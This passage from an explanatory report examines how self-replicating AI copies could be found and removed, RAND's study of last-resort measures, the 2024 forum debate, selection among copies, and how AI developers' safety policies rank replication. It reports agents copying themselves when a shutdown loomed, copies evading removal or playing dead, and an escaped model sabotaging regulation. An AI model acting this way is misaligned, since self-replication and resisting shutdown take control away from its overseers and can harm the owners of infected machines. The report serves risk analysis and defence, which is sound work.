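Someone who notices a copy still has to work out whether it spread there on its own. Antivirus companies usually identify a worm by its code. Once one company has a sample, it can send out a description that computers everywhere can use to search for a match. An open-weight model's file is also easy to recognise, but it is identical on the machine of someone who downloaded it for a school project. The harness and its instructions would be better evidence, but an agent can rewrite both.

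### Finding every copy

Many older worms turned the machines they infected into a botnet, a network controlled by one operator. The machines regularly checked a server for commands, so anyone who took over the server, or its web address, could see which machines were infected. A replica with its own weights doesn't have to contact anyone because, as Air and colleagues point out, it has no outside dependencies once the transfer is complete. Defenders would have to check machines one by one, or wait for a copy to reveal itself by attacking something.

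Copies that depend on one another are easier to find. In Guan and colleagues' design, most copies were harnesses that relied on the few machines able to run the model. A defender who found one of those machines could trace its connections to the copies using it, and shutting it down would stop those copies from acting until they found a replacement. The spread has no single point of control, as Guan and colleagues say, but it depended far more on a few machines than on the rest.

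### Getting access to the machines

A company can delete copies from its own computers, but an outsider who breaks into someone else's computer to delete one usually commits a crime, even if the owner would welcome the help. Police can ask a court for permission, but a court's authority normally ends at the border. Air and colleagues' chain of replicas ran through four countries in less than three hours. Cleaning those four machines without their owners' help could have taken four sets of legal requests.

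Smaller models make this problem worse because they can run outside data centres. Nolan notes that frontier models, some of which may have more than five trillion parameters, have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. Data centres also have staff who can act on a warning, whereas the owner of a cheap TV box may never see one, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting the device or gone out of business.

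### Removing the copies and keeping them out

Deleting a copy is usually the easiest part of a clean-up. An administrator can disconnect the machine, erase its disks and reinstall everything, but a hospital or a water company can't do that to all its computers at once. An agent may also respond during the clean-up. Pan and colleagues' agents sometimes copied themselves elsewhere when they saw signs of a shutdown, so it would be safer to act on many machines at the same time. The copies can keep spreading while that is being organised.

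After a copy is removed, the machine has to be made more secure, or another copy will get in the same way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four measures that still block an adaptive worm: isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and keys, patching software, and segmentation (dividing a network so that each machine can reach only a few others). Patching is the weakest against an agent that can change its methods, because closing one flaw leaves the others open.

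Segmentation should hold up better because it doesn't depend on knowing which flaw the agent will use next. Guan and colleagues describe their test network as the worst case in this respect, since every machine could reach every other.

If the weights are public, removing every copy that has spread may not stop the replication for good, because anyone who still has the harness can download the model and launch it again.

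### Why one missed copy matters

Suppose that there are 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they find them all is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

If a model has made 1,000 copies of itself and defenders have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that they find every copy is about 4 in 100,000. On average, ten copies survive. To have even odds of finding every copy, defenders would need a 99.93% chance of finding each one.

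At the earlier example rates (each copy makes 0.35 new ones a day and has a 10% daily chance of removal), ten survivors would grow back to 1,000 in about 18 days. Even a single survivor would have a 71% chance of starting a lasting population. Most crimes don't work this way. If police arrest 99% of a gang, the remaining 1% normally can't replace the others in three weeks.

Searching again helps most if defenders do it immediately. If they are just as likely to find each surviving copy the second time, the chance that they have removed every copy rises to about 90%, and a third search raises it to 99.9%. If they wait a week before the second search, the surviving copies multiply, and the chance of success after that search is less than 60% instead of about 90%.

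Repeated searches also help only if copies are missed by chance. If ten copies survived because they are on machines whose owners never answer, the second search will miss the same ten. In practice, copies are probably missed more often for reasons like this than by chance, so the 90% figure is optimistic.

#### Winning without finding every copy

Defenders can still shrink the population of copies by removing them faster than new ones appear, and slowing the copying helps as well as speeding up removal. If agents choose targets at random and owners fix half of the vulnerable machines, half of the attempts fail and the copying rate drops from 0.35 to 0.175 per day. The population then shrinks if copies last less than 5.7 days on average, instead of 2.9. If owners fix more than 71% of the machines, it shrinks even if nobody removes copies any faster than before, just as vaccination can end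 an epidemic without reaching everyone.

Defenders also have some time to act. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of a small network, because it needed hundreds of responses from the model for each target. The researchers expect this time to shrink as models and hardware improve, and they want organisations to use AI to look for weaknesses in their own networks before a worm does. They also recommend automating patch testing, since administrators often delay installing a patch until they know it won't break anything.

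### How past outbreaks ended

Defenders have fought large outbreaks of self-copying software for almost 40 years, with mixed results.

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Main remedies | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000, by a rough guess at the time | Programmers took the worm apart and sent out fixes | Administrators cleared most machines within days |
| Conficker, 2008 | Millions, in more than 190 countries | A patch, and control of the web addresses it used | Hundreds of thousands of machines still had it ten years later |
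| Waledac, dismantled in 2010 | 70,000–90,000 | A court order that cut off 277 web addresses | The botnet was largely crippled |
| Ramnit, dismantled in 2015 | 3.2 million at its peak | Europol and the security company Symantec took down its command servers | New infections appeared about nine months later |
| Mirai, 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak | Restarts, new passwords and the prosecution of its authors | Variants kept spreading |
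| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 300,000 | A patch and a kill switch | The main outbreak ended within four days |

The Morris worm is the only one that people removed quickly and almost completely. The internet then had about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities and research centres with expert administrators, many of whom knew one another. A worm on home devices today would face few such administrators.

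The Mirai malware is the closest precedent for copies on household devices. It infected cameras, routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which was stored only in memory, but another infected machine could reinfect the device within minutes unless the owner changed the password. In 2017 three men pleaded guilty to creating Mirai, but one of them had already published the code and other people were using it. An open-weight model and a published harness would present the same problem.

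#### Patches

A patch stops a worm only on machines whose owners install it. Microsoft patched the flaw behind Conficker about a month before the worm appeared, and the flaw behind WannaCry two months before that outbreak. Both worms still infected huge numbers of machines.

A patch protects less against an agent, and its announcement can point the agent to a flaw that many owners haven't fixed yet. Guan and colleagues think that a worm like theirs could use such a flaw within hours. But they note that most real attacks use known flaws and careless settings, so fast patching would still remove many of an agent's targets.

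#### Kill switches

The WannaCry worm tried to contact a certain web address and shut itself down if it got a response. A security researcher saw the address in the code and registered it for about $10, which stopped most of the spread but didn't help people whose files were already encrypted.

This was luck, because the worm's creators had included the check themselves. An agent has no such switch unless the person who launched it built one in. The closest equivalent would be a weakness that all the copies share. Copies of the same model have the same weights, and if the model is open, defenders can study it for as long as they like. They might find a piece of text that reliably makes it stop, and leave that text where copies are likely to read it. This is still speculative, and it could fail if someone retrained the model or the copies switched to a different one.

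#### Seized command servers

Taking over a botnet's command servers has worked well because it affects every infected machine at once without requiring access to any of them. To stop Conficker, a group of companies and researchers predicted which web addresses the worm would contact for orders and registered them first. Most infected machines stayed infected, but the worm's operators could no longer use them. The approach was less effective against Ramnit. Part of its infrastructure survived, and by January 2017 it was again one of the five most active programs of its kind.

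A replica that carries its own weights and instructions has no command server to seize. Seizure could still work against copies that depend on something central, such as a closed model's API, a cloud account or a small number of machines with graphics processors.

### RAND's study of last resorts

If an ordinary clean-up failed and the copies threatened a catastrophe, a government might consider more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The study assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens the survival of the government or of people on a vast scale. Such a system would be far more dangerous than any in the replication experiments.

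#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead detonated high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. To produce the strongest pulse at ground level, it has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. At that height, only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area a little smaller than Iceland, gets more than 75% of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with a pause after each one for the atmosphere to recover.

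Nobody can know in advance how many computers the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear detonations would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse might do more damage to power grids, which would hurt both the AI and the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met.

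#### Shutting down the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop the copies from spreading further and coordinating with one another. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

- **Routing.** The government could try to stop the largest network companies from passing traffic to one another. It would need control of nearly all of them at once, and many are outside the United States.
- **The address directory.** Twelve organisations run the central servers of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep most of the internet working for about a day, however, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
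- **Physical connections.** The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10–20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private lines would still carry some.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to organise its removal without the internet, so a shutdown would reduce the copying rate but probably the removal rate too. Any surviving copies could start spreading again when the connections came back.

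#### Hunter AI

Vermeer also considers using AI against AI. One idea, from a RAND colleague, is "digital vermin", simple programs that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another is a hunter AI that would spread to infected machines and delete the copies it found.

An AI used to hunt down a self-replicating AI could have whole data centres to itself, while its target would have to gather computing power from many different machines. But the hunter might need as much independence as its target to succeed, and the restrictions that kept it under human control could make it too weak.

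People have used simpler programs to remove self-replicating software. Tomlinson's Reaper removed Creeper from a small network whose operators all cooperated. In 2003, someone released a worm called Welchia that deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia produced so much traffic that it also disrupted many networks.

#### What Vermeer concludes

Vermeer finds that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. AI tools look more promising than the other two options considered, but they are highly speculative and carry their own risks. Planning with other countries and companies would make more options available in a crisis, such as coordinated local and national responses. Vermeer emphasises prevention because there may be no good way to deal with a rogue AI after it has spread.

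The study is better evidence against these three global measures than against removal in general. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as segmenting networks and cutting power to data centres, and suggests that cutting power would often be better than a pulse. If the copies were small models sending spam from TV boxes, any of the global measures except perhaps a hunter AI would do much more harm than the copies.

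### RAND's crisis exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which a total of 50 people played senior members of the US National Security Council. The players included current and former officials and analysts from RAND and elsewhere. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it.

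In every run, the players' first problem was working out whether China or a rogue AI was responsible. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They couldn't do both, and a wrong guess could have started a war with a country whose help they needed.

Players found some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be infected.

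In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide, for no known reason. The players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they didn't know which ones to target and thought the government had little ability to shut them down. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications needed to organise a response. Players also noted that the United States had no detailed plan for such an attack.

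Many players thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That is weak evidence about real outbreaks, because the scenario had placed the agents in systems all over the world before anyone could respond. The difficulty with attribution is more informative, because it arose in all four runs, before the players knew that AI was involved, and would arise even if the copies were few and easy to delete.

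### Which models defenders could contain

People who think removal is feasible argue mainly that large models need scarce hardware and their transfers are easy to detect, that cloud companies can cut copies off, and that defenders will have better AI than the copies do. The strength of each argument depends heavily on the size of the model.

| Size of model | Would hardware and traffic reveal it? | Could a provider cut it off? | Would better AI help defenders? |
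|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of parameters | Usually | Usually, unless a state or criminal group hosts it | Less, if the escaped model is one of the best |
| About 27–122 billion | Sometimes | Yes, on rented machines | Yes |
| Under 10 billion | Rarely | Only the owner's internet provider | Yes, but often nobody would install the fixes |

#### Scarce hardware and visible traffic

The experts who spoke to Live Science were thinking mainly of the largest models, and they are probably right about those. So few data centres could host a model like Kimi K3 that defenders could list them and check each one.

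The argument is weaker for models such as the Qwen ones in Air and colleagues' experiments. These need only one or two data-centre processors, so they would be hard to notice at companies that work with AI. Air and colleagues note that the two smaller Qwen models that copied themselves could fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. A copy on a gaming computer would slow the owner's games, but the owner might blame something else.

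The argument mostly fails for models with fewer than ten billion parameters, because the file is about as large as a digital film and the hardware to run it is widely available.

#### Cloud companies

A cloud company can switch off a machine it rents out without asking anyone's permission, and its payment records might lead to other copies. This makes cloud companies a strong defence against very large models, which would have trouble finding enough hardware elsewhere. They are a less reliable defence against medium-sized models, because an agent could spread its copies among many small companies in different countries.

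Providers of closed models can also cut off agents that don't carry their own weights, such as those in *Personality Self-Replicators*, if they can tell these agents apart from ordinary customers. The agents might then move to another company's model or to an open one. Guan and colleagues add that a future worm could steal its victims' cloud accounts and access keys, and then the provider would have to cut off the victims too.

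None of this applies to a small model on a hijacked household device. The owner's internet provider could disconnect the device or block its connections to other machines, but it would first have to notice the infection.

#### Better AI for defenders

Most self-copying agents would probably run on open-weight models, which AISI estimates trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Developers of closed models can also run them on far more hardware. Defenders could use that lead to find and fix flaws before the agents exploited them, and to search network records for signs of copies.

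This advantage would be smaller if the escaped model were a developer's newest one. Defenders might then have no better model, though they could still run many more copies of the same one.

Better AI can help people notice, identify and locate copies, but it can't give a police force authority in another country or persuade the owner of a TV box to replace it. These are the main obstacles to removing the smallest models, so better AI helps least with the copies that would be hardest to remove by other means. Zhou and Freeman think such copies would be hard to shut down because they have no central point to switch off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

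## How much harm surviving copies could do

Copies that nobody can remove would cause a disaster only if they did great harm themselves, helped people do it, or became much more capable than they were when they escaped. Malware can persist without causing a disaster, as the Conficker worm did after its operators could no longer use it.

### From survival to serious harm

Copies that rent machines need money, and Leike thought an escaped model might turn to crime to get it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) gives the example of an agent that starts a pyramid scheme after its owner tells it to increase its holdings. The scheme would run as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically and is hard to take down. If the agent also ran on decentralised machines, there might be no way to stop it, no money to seize and nobody to prosecute.

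At the rental prices given earlier, a thousand copies of a small Qwen model would need about $9–18 million a year to keep running. A successful criminal gang might take that much from its victims. The losses would be terrible for them but would barely affect a national economy.

Attacks on infrastructure could do far more damage, and programs that can't reason have already carried them out. Guan and colleagues point out that the WannaCry worm disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, and that another worm, NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. But an agent that is trying to survive has good reason to avoid such attacks, because it needs electricity and the internet, and wiping a machine would delete its own copy there. Deliberate destruction is more likely from copies that somebody launched for that purpose. Copies might also do damage by accident, as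 the Morris worm did.

Other people could exploit the copies too. Criminals might steal an escaped model, and Leike warned that its paying customers might also misuse it. Goedecke suggested that a model might escape by passing as an open-weight release, and compared being a good coding agent to holding down a job. The copies wouldn't remember the escape or need a shared plan. The main danger might then come from the customers, who would have a powerful model that no company could restrict. This kind of escape would do much the same harm as thieves stealing the weights and publishing them.

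Copies could also interfere with efforts to control AI. Leike gives the example of a model that sabotages regulation meant to police rogue AI systems. Copies could hinder control even without sabotage, because a government can order a company to stop training a new model but has no one to give such an order to when copies run on stolen machines.

The most serious possibility is that the copies grow into a large workforce or retrain themselves into something more capable. How far either could go depends partly on whether the copies could keep up with AI companies.

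### Falling behind the developers

Leike thought an escaped model probably couldn't keep up with newer models. To build a better model, it would need many processors and world-class research skills. If it had those skills, its developer could use the same model for the same research with far more hardware. As developers released newer models, the escaped one would become outdated and lose influence. Leike expected it to settle into an economic niche that paid its cloud bills, where it could cause "a lot of chaos and harm" but not necessarily a catastrophe.

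An escaped model that tried to improve itself would also face the same alignment problem as its developer. It couldn't guarantee that a retrained version would keep its goals.

Models have become much better at AI research since Leike wrote in 2023, so a lack of skill is now less of an obstacle. Hardware is still a large obstacle. Renting machines for 10,000 copies of a small Qwen model would cost $88–175 million a year, and the copies would still have only a small model's abilities. Training a large model also takes thousands of processors with very fast connections between them, which scattered stolen machines can't provide.

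Retraining a model to be better at one thing is much cheaper. Guan and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues (2026) on the hacking abilities of AI, in which a 32-billion-parameter model improved by more than 40% after prompt refinement and training on its own output. This took the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, which would cost about $20–32 to rent. A population of copies could therefore fall behind in general ability while getting better at breaking into machines.

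Falling behind newer models would limit some kinds of harm more than others. Copies would have to outdo the newest models to dominate the economy, but they could rob a small firm just by getting past its defences, which may not have changed in years.

### The 2024 debate

The best-known public debate about these questions began on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, written in collaboration with Épiphanie Gédéon, Segerie (2024) made the case for alarm. Segerie argued that if an open-weight or leaked model could earn enough to survive and reproduce, and could adapt to avoid being shut down, it would probably be too late to get rid of it.

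Segerie put a 60% probability on fully adaptive agents of this kind starting an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control, though he did not expect the first such agents to kill everyone. He reasoned that competition among copies would favour those that were more capable and better at preserving themselves. He considered open-weight models a severe threat and wanted an international treaty against the spread of models with this ability.

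Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the threat was not very compelling. He argued that copies would have to operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find them, while improving as fast as the leading companies with far less hardware. As they grew, their increased activity would make them easier to detect, and spending large sums would attract the police. He thought it would be hard to stop copies from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power.

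Ngo accepted that a superintelligent model could overcome all this. For models of roughly human ability, he was more worried about the millions of copies that people would deploy deliberately. Some would do very sensitive work, where a misaligned model could subvert important institutions from the inside. He compared escaped agents to North Korea's weapons programme during a race between the United States and China to build something worse than nuclear weapons. He thought escaped agents would be a real but smaller problem, and that countries able to solve the main problem could solve this one too.

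#### Whether payment is a choke point

Ngo's point about payment holds only if the companies that rent out processors know who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) had already proposed that the US government require such companies to keep records and report high-risk customers, whose access they could suspend at any time. But the scheme would apply only above a threshold. The government would set it to catch the development of powerful new models while sparing most other customers. Copies that each rented one or two processors would fall far below the threshold, unless someone realised they belonged together.

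In 2024 even larger customers could avoid identity checks. A commenter in the debate reported renting three servers, each with eight H100s, the week before without one. Together, the 24 processors would have had enough memory for Kimi K3. Checks on payments have gaps too. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes how people now use crypto tokens to buy and sell AI computing power, and how software makes financial transactions without human involvement, while regulation lags behind. Payment checks could become a way to control access, but this would take a good deal of work by governments and companies.

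Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, gave the most detailed answer to Ngo. He noted that many of the world's processors are untracked and that agents could buy or rent them through intermediaries. If the agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate groups, finding one might not expose the others. Governments have struggled to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks completely, even with great resources.

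Wijk argued only that rogue agents of about human ability might be difficult to shut down completely. He agreed with Ngo that people could limit the agents' scale, and thought the agents would probably need much greater abilities or resources to do significant damage. His answer therefore supports Segerie's claim that copies could survive, but not the claim that their survival would lead to catastrophe.

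Another commenter raised an economic objection to the idea that copies could support themselves through honest work. If an agent can earn more than its hardware costs, companies will run similar agents for profit, and their competition will raise hardware prices and lower pay for the work until little profit is left. The objection seems right for ordinary work, but this competition would push escaped copies towards crime and stolen machines, where legitimate companies don't compete.

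#### What happens during a slowdown

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of Ngo's argument but worried that it might fail if governments and companies slowed AI development because it had become too dangerous. Escaped copies fall behind because developers keep moving ahead, but if developers slowed down, the copies might not. They would also have no human employees, through whom authorities can usually find an AI project. Greenblatt guessed that fairly powerful AI systems at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

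Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrict escaped copies as well. This is persuasive for large models, because a pause would probably involve close control of the data centres they need, but less so for copies on household devices, which a pause on large training runs wouldn't affect. However, those copies would have far too little hardware to train a leading model, so they also threaten the purpose of a pause less.

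Ngo also objected that possible trouble an indefinite number of years away didn't justify phrases like "we are screwed". Segerie conceded that the phrase went a bit too far, but maintained that agents nobody could stop might still lead to a loss of control.

### Selection among copies

Segerie's fear that copies would become more dangerous over time comes largely from an argument about natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, bases it on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

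- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention.** Later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness.** Some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes or living things. If copies of a model meet them, traits that help copies spread will become more common, regardless of the first copy's goals. Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish" but doesn't mean that the copies have intentions. A copy that ignores shutdown requests will last longer than one that obeys them, even if neither has the goal of surviving.

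A small advantage can be enough. Suppose that ordinary copies have a removal rate of 0.10 a day, as in the earlier example, and that one copy in a thousand is harder to find and has a rate of 0.05. If p is the share of copies that are hard to find, p₀ is that share at the start, and both kinds make new copies equally quickly, then after t days:

p/(1 − p) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × e^(0.05t)

The hard-to-find copies would make up half the population after about 138 days and 99% after about 230. The formula still works when the copies run out of new machines, because it depends only on the difference between the two removal rates.

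Attempts to remove the copies can speed this up, much as an incomplete course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria behind. In the next example, each search finds 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-find ones. The figures are averages and ignore copying between searches.

| | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-find copies | Share that are hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 990 | 10 | 1% |
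| After one search | 9.9 | 5 | 34% |
| After two searches | 0.1 | 2.5 | 96% |

#### Whether model copies meet the conditions

Copies easily retain a model's traits, because a computer can copy a file exactly. But natural selection requires variation, and exact copies don't vary. Copying errors are rare, and computers routinely detect them, so any useful variation would have to come from changes that the agents or people make.

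*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) groups the ways an agent can change itself into changes to its model, its memory and its tools. Retraining the model is the hardest, since it takes more computing power than running it. Changing the memory or tools is much easier, and a copy can pass those changes on as ordinary files. Zhou and Freeman's small models did something similar by writing notes for later copies, but better set-up skills are not evidence that selection would change the copies' goals.

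Selection would also require enough generations. Hendrycks argues that the number of generations matters more than the time they take, and suggests that several generations of AI could pass within minutes. Copies that have to find and break into machines are much slower. Guan and colleagues' worm reached at most seven generations in a week. If a copy on a household device takes 28–150 hours to make another, there could be about 58–313 generations in a year. The example above needs only about 14, which take 138 days at ten days each. Selection could therefore matter over months or years if the copies survived that long and had useful differences to pass on.

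Ngo considered the selection argument fairly weak, partly because evolution is much slower than deliberate design. Segerie agreed that evolution is slow but expected much of the copies' improvement to come from people making open-weight models smaller and cheaper to run. Capable agents might also deliberately improve themselves instead of relying on lucky changes. Either would speed up the copies' improvement but make it depend less on natural selection.

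#### Who does the selecting

Hendrycks was writing mainly about companies and armed forces that adopt whichever AI systems help them compete. In that setting, people still do most of the selecting. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise argues that, at least initially, humans will decide which systems get computing power, and so which lineages grow.

Biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings. A breeder can select for obedience, as people have done with dogs. A thief who runs stolen weights is also a breeder, because the thief decides which versions to keep. Copies that spread by themselves are in an ecosystem, where the versions that last are the ones people fail to remove. The selection argument is therefore stronger for uncontrolled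 copies than for the commercial systems that Hendrycks mainly discusses. This is a reason to consider autonomous replication worse than theft, even if both begin with the same model.

Scholars disagree about how soon this could happen. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This principle supports preparing early but doesn't show that the danger is near. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), Rana and Singh want regulators to have a measurable way to tell when a system's capacity to evolve is great enough to need controls. They would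 assess the whole system around a model as well as the model.

Selection also wouldn't necessarily make copies more harmful. A copy that steals money or slows down its host gives people a reason to look for it, while one that uses little power and does nothing noticeable may last for years. Segerie mentions that an AI might play dead to avoid elimination. A population of such quiet copies might be only a nuisance, but it would be hard to remove if the copies later acquired a more capable model.

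### Whether small models are capable enough

The models that would be hardest to remove are small, which limits the harm they can do. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the model that ran on a single processor succeeded in 44% of its individual attempts to exploit a weakness. Guan and colleagues think models of this size already make good enough decisions to be dangerous but know too few technical details, and that a good harness can supply those details.

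*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* judges the experiment to be stronger evidence of a worm's ability to adapt than of its ability to work unnoticed. Guan and colleagues also cite a 2025 assessment by Chen and colleagues, in which none of 17 models completed an attack from start to finish against state-of-the-art defences. Models have improved much since then, but the worm experiment doesn't contradict that result, because its test network had no such defences.

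Small models could probably do the kind of damage that WannaCry and NotPetya did, since those were much simpler programs. They would need to reach enough poorly defended machines and either have a destructive goal or make a destructive mistake. A commenter on Segerie's post thought replicating agents might harm the digital world as much as a major solar flare, bringing down banks and compromising almost every connected device. The commenter thought human extinction would require further steps and was much less plausible.

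Larger models can already do more. Guan and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which Claude did 80–90% of the work and needed human intervention at only four to six important decisions. No TV box could run a model that large, but small models are improving. One that could run such a campaign by itself would give copies on household devices a much wider range of possible crimes and targets.

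Developers would eventually have much better models than the surviving copies, and well-defended organisations would probably be using them. The copies would do most of their damage where people had neglected their defences. Better models wouldn't protect against some kinds of harm, though. If a small model became good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, its advice would be just as dangerous after its developers had released something better.

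## How developers and governments rank the two dangers

Leading AI developers publish policies listing the model abilities that would make them add safeguards or stop work, and governments have begun to write similar lists into law. Few of these texts directly compare autonomous replication with weight theft, but readers can check whether each text covers a model's escape or theft by people, and which of the two leads to action. In 2023 two companies put replication high on their lists, and both have since moved it down.

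### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse much easier, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level whose safeguards weren't ready.

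The replication test had five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. One task was to build a simple worm that could spread to almost undefended machines, and another was to add a feature to web software. Anthropic made the tasks easier than real replication so that it would have some warning.

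Anthropic's policy grouped theft and escape together as "containment" risks, but Anthropic thought a level 3 model was unlikely to get past even simple security to take its own weights, or to survive for long in the outside world. It worried mainly that someone would steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe. It saw only a small risk that later improvements would let a stolen model survive and spread. So even when replication was a trigger for security measures, they were mainly meant to stop thieves.

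Anthropic reserved real escape for level 4, which it only sketched. A level 4 model might be able to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, although a focused human effort could still stop it. Anthropic thought that systems able to withstand such an effort might belong at an even higher level. Security at level 4 should make stealing the model prohibitively costly, even for a state helped by many employees "and the model itself".

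In October 2024 Anthropic turned the replication threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but now believed that replication abilities at the level it had first considered didn't require level 3 safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

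By 2025, the checkpoint in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The policy mentioned replication only in brackets, as an example of another ability that might need similar attention. A complete rewrite in February 2026 left replication out of the thresholds.

The version that took effect on July 8, 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns automated research, and one concerns misaligned AI systems that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings. An escape might count under the last, which covers sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. But someone would have to show that the escape was that serious, because the ability to replicate no longer meets a threshold by itself.

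### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models from low to critical in several areas. A model was critical for autonomy if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, get its own weights past the security then in place, or carry out AI research with no human help. OpenAI would not develop a model further if it was still critical after safeguards. A model that could help an expert create a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones would also be rated critical.

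OpenAI reasoned that a model able to escape or replicate would be very difficult to control and might adapt when people tried to shut it down. In 2023, this concern about missing human control was enough to put replication in the highest category.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) divided autonomy into separate parts. Self-improvement became one of three "tracked" categories, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Replication became a "research" category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold that could delay a release. Self-exfiltration also lost its own threshold. OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini, the first models it launched under the new rules, against the three tracked categories.

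OpenAI explained that its threat models for replication, meaning its accounts of how the harm would come about, were not yet mature enough. It said replication could become a tracked category later. To qualify, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- **Plausible.** There is a believable path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can show how close a model is.
- **Severe.** The harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
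- **New.** People couldn't cause the same harm with the tools of 2021.
- **Immediate or irremediable.** The harm is felt at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

OpenAI didn't say which criteria replication failed to meet. The case for tracking it is strongest on the last criterion, because copies may be so hard to remove. Whether it meets the severity criterion is more doubtful, because copies could survive for years and be only a nuisance. Replication was also hard to measure in April 2025, the month AISI published RepliBench.

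The new definition of replication is also narrow, since it excludes harm that a model does by using abilities in the tracked categories. If a model spread by hacking, much of the danger would fall under cybersecurity, where OpenAI does require safeguards. OpenAI noted under that category that a model able to break out of its test environment could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The research category therefore mostly covers models that spread by other means, such as by renting machines with money from fraud.

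In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that replication should have stayed at the top level. Mowshowitz thinks an approach that would "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" is doomed, especially when the danger is a system that acts by itself. This is a fair objection to the demand for a mature threat model, because an agent that can change its plans may do harm in a way nobody described beforehand, but a company still needs some idea of what it is testing for before it can set a threshold.

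### Google DeepMind's thresholds

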